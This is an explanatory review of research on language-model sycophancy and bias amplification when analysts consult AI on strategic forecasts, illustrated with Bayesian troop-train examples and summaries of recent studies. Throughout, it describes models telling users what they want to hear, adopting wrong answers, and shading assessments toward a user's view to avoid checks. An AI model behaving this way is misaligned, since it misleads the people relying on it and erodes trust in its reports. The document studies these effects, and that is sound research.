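# Sycophancy and bias amplification when language models assist strategic judgment

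## How a language model can change an analyst's judgment

A language model is an AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions in conversation. Intelligence analysts, executives and officials now consult these models on strategic judgments, which are decisions and forecasts based on incomplete, ambiguous evidence about what other actors will do. The models are prone to sycophancy, which means they move their answers toward what the user believes or wants further than the evidence warrants. This stems in part from training on human ratings. Many researchers worry that sycophancy causes bias amplification, which leaves an error or slant in the user's view larger than it would have been without the consultation. Experiments with people have given mixed results on whether this happens.

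Suppose an analyst is following a large country that has been threatening a smaller neighbour for weeks. Reports arrive that troop trains are heading for the border. The analyst thinks this probably means an attack rather than an exercise, tells a language model so, and asks it to assess the reports. The analyst's initial leaning, meaning the view they favour before consulting the model, is that an attack is coming.

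A language model's answer may correct the analyst, for instance by raising the possibility that a government that only wants to frighten its neighbour would send the same trains. It may reinforce the analyst's error by listing every sign that fits an attack and none that fits an exercise. It may also replace that error with a new one, as when the model misidentifies the units as a training brigade and the analyst drops a warning that had some basis. Or the conversation may leave the estimate unchanged and only make the analyst more or less confident in it.

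Researchers who count only changed opinions would miss a shift in confidence alone. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used assistants with different personas for everyday tasks. The persona made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions, but those who talked with the "objective" assistant were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked with the ordinary one. Confidence here means a person's assurance that an estimate is sound. Some experimenters instead ask people how likely they think they are to be right, which is a probability, so a rise in "confidence" in their results is sometimes reinforcement.

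### Putting numbers on the troop trains

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence, and a posterior is the probability after taking that evidence into account. What connects them is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule in odds form is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

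where odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 60 percent is 60 to 40, or odds of 1.5.

The CIA experimented with this rule in the 1960s. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, by the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, uses an example close to the case above. If a deployment to a border is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2. Suppose the analyst put the probability of an attack at 60 percent before the trains moved, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 percent.

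Whether 2 is the right ratio depends on which alternative the analyst compares with an attack. In Zlotnick's example, a big power threatens a small neighbour and finally invades. Troop movements are strong evidence of invasion if the alternative is calm. But weeks of grim warnings have already made calm implausible, and the remaining alternative is heavy pressure just short of war, which would bring troops to the border almost as often as an invasion would. The ratio therefore drops to about 1, and the reports barely change the odds. If this is also the correct reading of the troop trains, with the exercise as a form of pressure, the evidence warrants 60 percent, and the analyst's 75 is 15 points too high.

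| Outcome | Likelihood ratio the analyst ends up using | Posterior | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consultation | 2 | 75% | 15 points too high |
| Model corrects the error | 1 | 60% | none |
| Model reinforces the error | 6 | 90% | 30 points too high |
| Model's own error replaces it | 1/6 | 20% | 40 points too low |
| Only confidence changes | 2 | 75%, held more or less firmly | 15 points too high |

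The estimate of 20 percent is further off than the estimate of 90 percent, but sycophancy cannot explain the larger error because the 20 percent estimate goes against what the analyst believed. A model with no sycophancy could still produce that estimate.

An analyst can be right to move further in the direction they already lean. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes University of Michigan experiments in which people read intelligence scenarios and judged the likelihood ratio of each event. When their own ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war (95 percent), they typically settled on 2 to 1 (67 percent). An agreeable assistant that pushed them toward 95 percent would have brought them closer to what their own reading of the evidence implied. Calling a shift bias amplification therefore requires some idea of what the estimate should have been.

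### Scoring the forecasts

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated analyst gives events a 75 percent chance, about three in four of them occur. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the analyst gives 75 percent to the attack and 75 percent to a second event, the passage of an emergency budget in the smaller country. The trains turn out to be for an exercise, no attack comes, and the budget passes. The attack forecast scores 0.75², or 0.5625, and the budget forecast scores 0.25², or 0.0625, for an average of 0.3125. If using a model had raised both forecasts to 90 percent, the average would have been 0.41, because squaring the errors makes the wrong forecast's score rise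 by more than the correct one's falls. At 60 percent on both, the average would have been 0.26.

An analyst can be well calibrated and still have very little insight. If one border crisis in four ends in an attack, an analyst who answers 25 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one crisis from another. That analyst has a Brier score of 0.1875 and can lower it only through better discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the crises that end in an attack and lower ones to the rest.

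Studies disagree about how much error professionals bring to a conversation with a model. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and finds strong overconfidence and a particular tendency toward false positives. But Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored over 1,500 forecasts that a strategic assessment unit produced over about six years, and found high calibration and discrimination. Drafting and review within a unit may remove errors that officials make on their own, which would partly explain the difference. If so, the risk of a model amplifying an analyst's errors is greatest when the analyst consults it alone, before any colleague has read the draft.

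### Who follows whom

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user's views. Automation bias is a user's tendency to rely on an automated aid, such as a model, more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an aid's advice when its accuracy warrants using it. Confirmation bias, which can occur without a machine, is seeking or weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes.

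A model that moves toward its user's view is not always being sycophantic. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue in *BASIL* that a user's opinion can be evidence. If the analyst has studied the large country's army for ten years and says "probably an attack", a rational adviser would shift somewhat toward that view. To separate this kind of shift from sycophancy, they also attribute the same opinion to an unnamed third party, and count as sycophancy only the extra shift that appears when the opinion is the user's own.

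The most striking figures on automation bias come from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. The effect was smaller among more experienced radiologists but did not disappear. As in the training-brigade error, a wrong answer from outside displaced a sound judgment.

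A tool can reinforce confirmation bias without being sycophantic, for example when an analyst asks it only for signs of an attack and it returns them. In 2021 *Intelligence After Next*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, criticised the AI systems of the day for helping analysts find supporting evidence but doing little to find contradictory evidence. Those systems searched imagery and documents for more of what the analyst had already specified.

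All of this can happen in one exchange. The analyst asks a leading question, the model's answer leans toward the view in the question, and the analyst takes the answer for an independent opinion. Suppose the analyst thinks an attack is 75 percent likely and believes that the model identifies attacks and exercises correctly three times out of four. An answer of "attack" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 to 0.25, or 3, and raises the odds from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent. But if the model would have answered "attack" to anyone whose question suggested one, its answer is equally probable whether the trains are for an invasion or an exercise. The true ratio is then 1, and the analyst, who should have stayed at 75 percent, has counted the same opinion twice.

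The analyst's reasoning in that exchange is sound except for the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. Batista and Griffiths (2026) describe the same error in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their account, a person who updates correctly, but does not realise that the chatbot picked its examples to fit the person's hypothesis, grows more certain without getting nearer the truth. They stress that this does not require confirmation bias. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) also starts from a rational user who believes the chatbot is impartial.

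Real users do seem to make this assumption. In experiments on personal conflicts, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people described a sycophantic model as "objective" and "fair" about as often as others described a non-sycophantic one. They also trusted it more. An analyst who trusts a model because it agrees is making a mistake that Zlotnick warned about with human sources. If an analyst's rating of a source's reliability depends on the favoured hypothesis, the analyst is in a "circular rut" that no mathematics can fix.

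Errors can also spread across an office. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) observe in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that forecasters who all look at identical information amount to a single forecaster. If five analysts consult the same model about the same question, they risk making correlated errors, which averaging their judgments does not remove. A factual error by the model, such as misidentifying a brigade, would reach all five. Pure sycophancy is less likely to cause correlated errors, because it would give different answers to analysts who disagree.

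### Compared with what?

Suppose the analyst would estimate 75 percent alone, 70 percent after talking to an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic model, and 60 percent after talking to a better model that ignored the user's opinion. The ordinary model leaves the analyst 5 points closer to the warranted estimate than no advice would, but 10 points further from it than the better model would. Two teams studying the same analyst and evidence could therefore disagree about whether sycophantic advice helps or harms, depending on which comparison they made.

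Published experiments differ in whether they include people who get no advice. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, one assistant had instructions to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. The difference between the groups shows that the slant of the advice matters, but without a group that got no advice, the experiment cannot show where people would have ended up on their own. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included people who had no chat, alongside users of a standard model and of a more sycophantic one. They could therefore measure whether people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together (convergence) or further apart (divergence) than people who had no advice. Bias amplification is also measured against people who had no advice.

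An agency choosing between a model and a second human reader needs a different baseline, which is a colleague's advice. Cheng and colleagues provide part of this baseline. They found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than human respondents did. That figure measures only what advisers write, and an analyst might still give more weight to a colleague's milder agreement than to a model's.

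The strictest test is whether an analyst and a model working together outperform whichever does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI on its own, the combination performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found a similar result in a forecasting tournament about business ventures, where combining the best human's predictions with the best model's did not beat that model alone. However, the tournament merged separate forecasts and did not let people and models interact.

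Sycophancy is only one possible reason for such a shortfall. The analyst may have overruled good advice, or the model may have given worse advice because it saw the analyst's opinion, which it does not see when working alone. The size of the gap does not show which happened, but the analyst should have relied on the advice more in the first case and less in the second.

### Why the answer key is missing

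A forecast about the next six months takes six months to score, and by then the model's maker may well have replaced the model. Analysts also have few comparable cases to learn from. Mellers and colleagues contrast the analyst with the psychiatrist, who can draw on data from thousands of patients. An analyst can't observe thousands of versions of the Syrian civil war, and earlier civil wars are fewer and more varied than patients with the same diagnosis. Outcomes can also be hard to classify. In 2023 people were still debating whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria counted as a cessation of hostilities.

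Warning of attack is also difficult because, as Zlotnick pointed out, next week usually looks like this week. A model that answered "exercise" to every report of troop trains could be right almost every time and still fail the one time the troops were going to attack. Researchers would have to follow a great many crises to collect a useful number of surprises.

The evidence may also be false, by accident or design. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Before that year, more than 200 agent and refugee reports had alleged missiles on the island, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. Zlotnick recounts that when the CIA replayed the case with Bayes' rule in 1967, it started from odds of 10 to 1 against Soviet strategic missiles as of January 1962. The evidence moved the odds to 3 to 1 against by mid-September and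 to even by the end of the first week of October. To allow for fabrication, the CIA raised each likelihood ratio to the power of the report's estimated reliability, so a ratio of 2 with a reliability of 50 percent counted as about 1.4.

The replay also showed that a large number of reports can contain few separate facts. Analysts had to count several reports of one event as a single item to avoid double counting, and the remaining items covered few subjects. Zlotnick cautioned that with so few items to multiply into the odds, the starting odds may affect the final odds more than the evidence does. A sycophantic model entrenches an initial leaning most in these conditions, because the record contains little that would contradict either the analyst or the model.

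A single outcome can reward the worse judgment. If the troop trains had carried an invasion force after all, the analyst whom the model pushed to 90 percent would have scored 0.01, better than the 0.16 of the analyst it corrected to 60 percent. Experimenters therefore often use questions that have known answers or resolve quickly. These are easier to score but lack much of the ambiguity that makes strategic judgment hard. Atwell and colleagues propose asking a model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, then checking whether they agree under Bayes' rule, which can be done without knowing the outcome. This check can expose an answer that shifted toward the user's view, but a model with consistent probabilities can still be wrong about what the trains are carrying.

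## What theory predicts about advice that leans toward the user

Researchers have built several mathematical models of a user who reasons correctly and consults a sycophantic assistant. In some, the user becomes certain of something false. In others, users who start with opposite views end up closer together. The results differ mainly because the researchers made different assumptions about what the assistant's replies contain and how much the user knows about their slant.

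### Evidence that fits the hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths treat sycophancy as a problem of sampling. Their user has seen some initial data, d₀, and holds a belief p(h | d₀) in each possible hypothesis h. The user picks one hypothesis, h*, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and types it into the chatbot. The chatbot returns a new piece of evidence, d₁, and the user updates by Bayes' rule:

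p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

An unbiased source draws d₁ from the true process in the world, regardless of h*. A sycophantic source draws d₁ from p(d | h*), so it returns the kind of evidence we would expect if h* were true. The user is unaware of the difference and does the same calculation in both cases.

With the unbiased source, the user gets to the truth. After n pieces of evidence, the logarithm of their belief in h is, apart from a constant,

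log p(h | d₀) + log p(d₁ | h) + … + log p(dₙ | h)

The first term stays fixed while the others accumulate, so the evidence eventually outweighs the starting belief. Belief concentrates on the hypothesis that gives the real evidence the highest average log probability. If one hypothesis is exactly right, belief in it approaches 100 percent.

The analyst in the earlier example thinks an attack is 60 percent likely, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Each report fits either an attack or an exercise and is right three times out of four, so a report that fits an attack triples the odds of an attack, and one that fits an exercise divides them by 3. If the trains are really for an exercise, a typical batch of eight reports from an unbiased source has two that fit an attack and six that fit an exercise. The odds fall to 1.5/81, and the analyst ends below 2 percent. If the analyst instead types "attack" into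 a sycophantic chatbot, the typical batch has six reports that fit an attack and two that fit an exercise. The odds rise to about 120 to 1, which is over 99 percent.

Batista and Griffiths then average over many users who start with the same belief and consult the sycophantic source once:

average posterior = ∫ [p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / A] × B dd₁

Here A is the probability the user assigns to d₁, which is the sum of p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀) over all hypotheses h′. B is the actual probability of d₁, which is the sum of p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀) over every hypothesis h* that users might type. Users type each hypothesis with probability equal to their belief in it, so A and B are equal and cancel. This leaves the integral of p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) over d₁, which equals p(h | d₀), the belief the users started with.

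The same result holds in the troop train example. If everyone in a large agency starts by putting the probability of an attack at 60 percent, then 60 percent of them type "attack" and 40 percent type "exercise". The chance of getting a report that fits an attack is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55 percent, and such a report raises a user's estimate to 82 percent. The other 45 percent of users drop to 33 percent, so the average stays at 60 percent.

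Individual users do not stay at 60 percent, though. Someone who keeps consulting the chatbot about the same h* keeps receiving samples from p(d | h*) and grows more certain of it. Eventually about 60 percent of the agency is nearly certain of an attack and 40 percent is nearly certain of an exercise, regardless of what the trains are carrying. If no attack comes, the average Brier score will have worsened from 0.36 to 0.60.

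A researcher who looked only at the average belief would find nothing wrong, since a steady average is also what good reasoning would produce. *Martingale Score* (2025) explains that when Bayesian reasoners share a prior, their average posterior should equal it, so the prior alone should not predict which way a belief will move. The paper measures entrenchment in language models by how far their reasoning breaks this rule. Batista and Griffiths' users follow the rule and still become entrenched. They would break it if everyone at 60 percent typed "attack" because it was the likelier option, since the average after one report would then be 70 percent.

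The users' only mistake is treating d₁ as independent evidence about the world. Batista and Griffiths also tested the prediction in a number-rule experiment.

### An assistant that nearly always agrees

Real assistants sometimes disagree, and users may suspect that they lean toward agreement. Suppose an assistant replies "the reports support your view" 90 percent of the time when the analyst's view is true and 80 percent of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio of an agreeing reply is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. An analyst who knows both figures moves from odds of 1.5 (60 percent) to about 1.69 (63 percent). An analyst who thinks the assistant agrees with false views only 30 percent of the time uses a ratio of 3 and moves to 82 percent.

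| Replies received | Analyst who knows the figure is 80% | Analyst who thinks it is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| One agreeing | 63% | 82% |
| Three agreeing | 68% | 98% |
| One disagreeing | 43% | 18% |

The third row assumes the replies are independent. If the assistant would only repeat its first reply, the second and third add no information, and the aware analyst should stay at 63 percent.

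If the replies are independent, an analyst gets three agreeing replies in a row 73 percent of the time when the view is true and 51 percent when it is false. Of the analysts who start out 60 percent confident and get three agreeing replies, 68 percent are right. The aware analyst is therefore well calibrated, while the unaware analyst's 98 percent is 30 points too high.

Disagreement from a sycophantic assistant is more informative than agreement. This assistant disagrees with a true view 10 percent of the time and with a false one 20 percent of the time, so a disagreeing reply halves the odds that the view is true and lowers the aware analyst's confidence to 43 percent. If the analyst acts on whichever outcome is more likely, only a disagreeing reply can change the decision. The unaware analyst's confidence drops too far, to 18 percent, because they believe the assistant would disagree with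 a false view 70 percent of the time.

Knowing about the slant removes only part of the damage. With no advice, the analyst's expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). After one reply, it is 0.275 for an analyst unaware of the slant, who would have done better without the assistant, and 0.235 for an aware one, who barely gains from it. It would be 0.15 if the assistant really did agree with false views only 30 percent of the time.

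*The Confidence Game* (2026), which models users deciding whether to delegate a task to an AI, divides such losses into "exploitation", which users can avoid by understanding how the AI reports, and "information destruction", which hurts every user, however sophisticated. In the analyst's case, information destruction accounts for about two-thirds of the loss. Under some conditions in the model, users who were too sceptical did worse than users who took reports at face value, because they turned away agents they should have delegated to.

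### Subtracting the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a model in which sycophancy does little harm on average. Two users want to estimate the same quantity, one leaning high and the other low. The AI has real evidence, a noisy signal s, and sends each user the message

m = s + βd

where d is +1 for the user who leans high and −1 for the one who leans low, and β is the degree of sycophancy. Users do not observe β, but they know its average value, β̄, and subtract it in the appropriate direction. Each user's final estimate is a weighted average of their prior and the corrected message, where the message gets weight w. The gap between the two users then changes by

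w × [2(β − β̄) − original gap]

Suppose two analysts estimate how many brigades the large country will move to the border. One expects 14, the other expects 6, and w is one half. The AI's evidence points to 11, but it shifts its answer 2 brigades toward each user's estimate, so it tells the first analyst 13 and the second 9. If both analysts expect a slant of 2, they work back to 11 and end at 12.5 and 8.5, which halves the gap between them from 8 to 4.

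If a new version of the AI adds a slant of 5 while the analysts still subtract 2, they end at 14 and 7. The unexpected sycophancy weakens the convergence but doesn't reverse it. The gap would grow only if the slant exceeded what the analysts expect by more than 4, which is half the original gap. Analysts who expect no slant would therefore still converge when the slant is 2, ending at 13.5 and 7.5.

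Conlon and Schwardmann's model must therefore differ from Batista and Griffiths' in more than awareness. Conlon and Schwardmann's users both receive the same evidence from the world with a slant added, and the shared evidence brings their beliefs closer together, whereas Batista and Griffiths' sycophantic source adds nothing to what the user typed.

The model also makes the slant unusually easy to remove. The slant is a single number whose direction the user knows, so subtracting it recovers the evidence, with some noise because β varies. The user can't do this with a bare "yes" from the assistant that nearly always agrees. Convergence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Analysts who subtract 6 when the true slant is 2 both arrive at 10.5, because they have corrected for a much larger slant than the true one.

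### How checking can produce sycophancy

Conlon and Schwardmann take the degree of sycophancy as given, whereas *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) derives it from how users check answers. In this paper, the user does not know how reliable a model is on the topic at hand. The company that makes the model wants it to look as reliable on that topic as advertised, and agreement with the user earns no reward. The company commits in advance to a reporting policy, which the user knows.

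If nobody checks the answers, such a company makes its model exaggerate its differences with the user rather than agree. A model with good evidence often gives answers far from the user's prior, while a model with poor evidence stays close to it, so the weaker model can pass for the better one only by moving further from the prior than its evidence justifies.

Cheng and Reshidi measure precision by the weight, between 0 and 1, that a model's estimate gives to its own evidence rather than to the prior. If the advertised precision is 0.97, the actual precision is 0.3 and nobody checks the answers, the company's best policy is to stretch every departure from the user's view by a factor of 1.8. The factor falls to 1.19 if users check a quarter of all answers at random, and is still about 1.06 if they check every answer.

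Sycophancy can appear when users check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. Checks tend to hurt a weaker model, because its answers are further from the truth, and it faces fewer of them when its answers are close to the user's view. A small shift toward that view makes a check noticeably less likely and adds very little error, because the added error grows with the square of the shift.

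Cheng and Reshidi work through a case with the same two precisions, in which the chance of a check rises from zero when an answer matches the user's view toward a quarter when it is very surprising. The company then does best by shifting about 85 percent of the model's assessments toward the user's view and exaggerating the rest.

Knowing the policy does not protect the user from this, because the company chose the policy expecting users to know it. Cheng and Reshidi prove that truthful reporting is never the company's best policy, whatever the pattern of checking. The company would still have an incentive to depart from truthful reporting even if training stopped rewarding agreement. The paper is purely theoretical and does not show that any company designs its training around users' checks.

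The theory also predicts that the shading varies by topic. When advertised precision is high enough, the shading is more severe on topics where the model's remaining uncertainty is large relative to the spread of its honest answers, as it is for many strategic questions. But if the model has almost no information about a topic, sycophancy fades, because its honest answers are all close to the user's prior and it has to exaggerate to appear informed.

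In this model, bold answers are more likely to come from the reliable source, which gives users a reason to check surprising answers less. Cheng and Reshidi show that checking them more is rational only if the stakes rise fast enough with surprise. In one of their examples, a user has to answer for an error only when the advice led them away from the status quo. An analyst whose draft contradicts the agency's established line may be in a similar position.

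### Spirals of false belief

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Kartik Chandra and three colleagues, simulates long conversations about a yes-or-no question. The user starts out giving each answer a 50 percent chance of being right. In each round, the user voices an opinion, choosing each answer with the probability they currently assign to it. The bot has two facts available, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth, and reports on one of them. With probability π, the bot is sycophantic and makes whichever claim would most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced, even if it is false. Otherwise, it picks a fact at random and reports it accurately.

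Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π and counted "catastrophic" spirals, in which the user at some point became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood. They first simulated users who assume that π is zero. These users almost never spiralled with an impartial bot. The rate was significantly higher when π was 10 percent, and it reached one half when π was 100 percent and the replies no longer depended on the facts. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate of 50 to 70 percent for π in current models.

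Restricting the bot to true facts lowered the rate but did not remove the effect. With two facts to choose from, a fully sycophantic bot can support a false opinion 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²), although only 40 percent of the facts favour it. These figures imply a tipping point at about 71 percent confidence in the falsehood. Users above it tend to become surer, while those below it tend to drift back toward the truth. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models the same feedback with differential equations and also finds a threshold beyond which sycophancy amplifies the user's starting view. In that model, strong and authentic outside evidence can reverse the process.

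Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how the bot chooses its sycophantic replies but not how often it gives them (π). This user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then learns about π and the question together. Spirals became much rarer, but were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when π was between 10 and 50 percent. At higher values of π, the rate of spirals declined because informed users detected the sycophancy and discounted the replies, though they then learned little about the question.

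Informed users did worse when the bot was restricted to true facts than when it could invent claims. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective use of facts is harder to detect statistically than invention.

Bayes' rule limits how often informed users can spiral. A user who understands the bot correctly and is 99 percent sure of something should be wrong only about once in a hundred times. The rate of spirals therefore cannot be much above 1 percent when averaged over all the levels of sycophancy the user thought possible. That would be a modest risk for a single analyst, but Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny increase matters for a product with a billion users.

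This result is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's, because users can discount sycophancy correctly on average while a few still end up badly wrong.

The spirals also take many rounds. One supporting fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so Chandra and colleagues' naive user, starting at 50 percent, needs twelve more supporting replies than opposing ones to reach 99 percent. Participants in the *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* experiment averaged 3.41 exchanges per discussion. Three supporting replies in a row would move the naive user from 50 percent to only 77 percent.

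### Questions that would separate the models

Conlon and Schwardmann assume that most users know the replies lean their way, while Batista and Griffiths assume that users do not. People's ratings fit Batista and Griffiths's assumption better. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, participants' ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between an ordinary assistant and two versions instructed to be sycophantic, perhaps because the ordinary one was already quite sycophantic. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

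But a user can call an assistant fair and still give its agreement little weight. A more direct test would show people identical replies that agree with them, and tell them whether the assistant had seen their opinion before replying. If the replies influenced people equally in both cases, people would not be discounting agreement from an assistant that knew their opinion.

It is unclear whether users can learn how large the slant is. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people who got feedback over 50 trials became better at translating an AI's stated confidence into its actual accuracy, although some never learned. Analysts rarely get feedback that fast. Conlon and Schwardmann found less convergence among people who used AI less than weekly, which fits their prediction about naive users. The result would also fit if frequent users gave the AI's message more weight, because a larger w also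 increases convergence. Cheng and colleagues found no significant evidence that experience with AI changed how sycophancy affected people's perceptions of the model.

Researchers could measure how much sycophantic replies still depend on the facts by using questions with known answers. They would give an assistant a user's opinion that is right in half the cases and wrong in the other half, then count how often it agrees with each. If it agreed equally often with right and wrong opinions, it would match Batista and Griffiths' source, which carries no information about the world. If it agreed more often with right opinions, its replies would contain some information that a user aware of the sycophancy could recover.

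Batista and Griffiths' steady average holds only if users sometimes voice their less favoured views to the model. Chat logs, combined with a record of what each user believed beforehand, could show whether they do.

Cheng and Reshidi's account would gain support if models still shaded their answers toward the user after developers stopped rewarding agreement in training, and did so most on topics where users are much more likely to check a surprising answer than an expected one. If the shading disappeared along with the reward, human ratings would be the simpler explanation.

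## How far models shift their answers toward the user's view

The simplest way to test for sycophancy is to ask a model the same question with and without the user's opinion and compare the answers. Sharma and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023 for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found that models adapted their answers to the user's stated view and gave up correct answers when the user challenged them.

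Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause of sycophancy in the ratings that developers use for training. Human raters choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. They found that both raters and preference models tended to favour answers that affirmed the user. This training therefore rewards a model for agreeing with users, even when they are wrong.

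In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that many researchers overstate the user's role when they describe sycophancy as a bid for the user's approval, because models also follow false claims from sources whose approval they have no reason to seek.

### Agreement with wrong answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave four-option exam questions to seven small open models. They put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before each question, always naming a wrong option. The models chose that option 63.7 percent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent. A model guessing at random would have chosen it 25 percent of the time, so not every agreement means that the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

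Users' claimed expertise made little difference to how often models agreed with them. Wang and colleagues report an effect of at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, although their detailed figures show a gap of 7 points for Pythia. Six of the seven models agreed with self-described experts no more often than with self-described beginners. An adviser who treated the user's opinion as evidence would have given the experts more weight.

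Human ratings cannot be the only cause of this behaviour. Three of the seven models (Pythia, OPT and Falcon) are base models, trained to continue text but not on ratings. When users described their expertise, Falcon agreed with them about nine times in ten, and Pythia and OPT more than half the time. Llama and Qwen, two models further trained as assistants, agreed less than half the time. The base models may simply have been copying, since "B" is a likely continuation of a text that has just called B the right answer. They also knew less about the subjects, so there was less knowledge for the user's opinion to override.

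Wang and colleagues also examined the internal states of Llama, which processes a prompt in 32 successive layers. When the prompt contained no user opinion, a preference for the correct option emerged at around layers 16 to 19. When it contained an opinion, the preference moved toward the user's option, and the correct one never gained a strong lead. The researchers then took the layer 32 state from a run without the opinion and inserted it into a run with the opinion, which sharply reduced agreement with the user. However, this result reveals little about the mechanism, because layer 32 is the last layer and replacing its state comes close to replacing the answer.

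### When moving toward the user is justified

A model that adopts a user's wrong answer to an exam question has made a mistake, but a model that shifts its forecast toward the user's view may be right to do so. Suppose a model puts the probability of an attack at 40 percent and of an exercise at 60 percent, and an analyst with a good record says that an attack is coming. If such analysts say this twice as often before attacks as before exercises, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the model should move to 57 percent. A move to 80 percent would be excessive. If the analyst has read only the reports that the model already has, the opinion adds less information and the model should move less.

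*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) distinguishes between a model that rationally revises its answer because of a new argument and one that gives in to social pressure because the user sounds certain. A number in the prompt can also affect the answer by itself. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) found that mentioning a higher arbitrary number mostly raised the estimates of six small, older models. An analyst who writes "I think 75 percent" may therefore raise the model's estimate even if the model gives no weight to the analyst's opinion.

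Atwell and colleagues try to isolate sycophancy by asking each question in three versions. In one task, the model reads part of a negotiation and estimates the probability of a deal given further evidence, such as both speakers being willing to compromise.

- **No opinion:** the prompt asks the model to suppose that the evidence is true.
- **Third party's opinion:** a person with a common first name believes there will be a deal because of the evidence.
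- **User's opinion:** the same sentence begins with "I believe".

A random first name says nothing about expertise, and neither does "I". The researchers measure the extra movement toward the user in log odds, the logarithm of the odds in Bayes' rule:

sycophancy = log odds with the user's opinion − log odds with the third party's opinion

These two versions are closely matched. The version with no opinion also presents the evidence as known, while the others present it as someone's reason for a belief. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning only one third party's view may hint at what the user thinks. If so, their measure understates sycophancy.

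Their other measure is how far the model's answer departs from Bayes' rule. For an outcome X and evidence E, the model's own prior and likelihoods imply a Bayes-consistent posterior of

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × (1 − P(X))]

The Bayesian error is the gap between this figure and the posterior the model states. To combine the gaps across questions, the researchers square them, average the squares and take the square root. They then measure how much this error changes when the prompt includes an opinion.

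Suppose a model gives a deal a 50 percent chance. It puts the probability that both sides are willing to compromise at 75 percent if there will be a deal and 25 percent if there won't. The formula gives a posterior of 75 percent. What sycophancy does to the error depends on the model's answer without an opinion:

| How the model handles the evidence | Answer with no opinion | Answer when the user expects a deal | Change in error |
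|---|---|---|---|
| Updates too little | 60% | 72% | falls from 15 points to 3 |
| Updates too little, then overshoots | 60% | 95% | rises from 15 points to 20 |
| Updates too much | 85% | 95% | rises from 10 points to 20 |

In the top row, sycophancy removes most of the error, but only because the user leans the same way as the evidence. If the user had expected no deal and the model had moved 12 points in that direction, it would have answered 48 percent, an error of 27 points. In the negotiation task, Atwell and colleagues always pair the user's opinion with evidence meant to support it, so their results there cover only the more favourable case.

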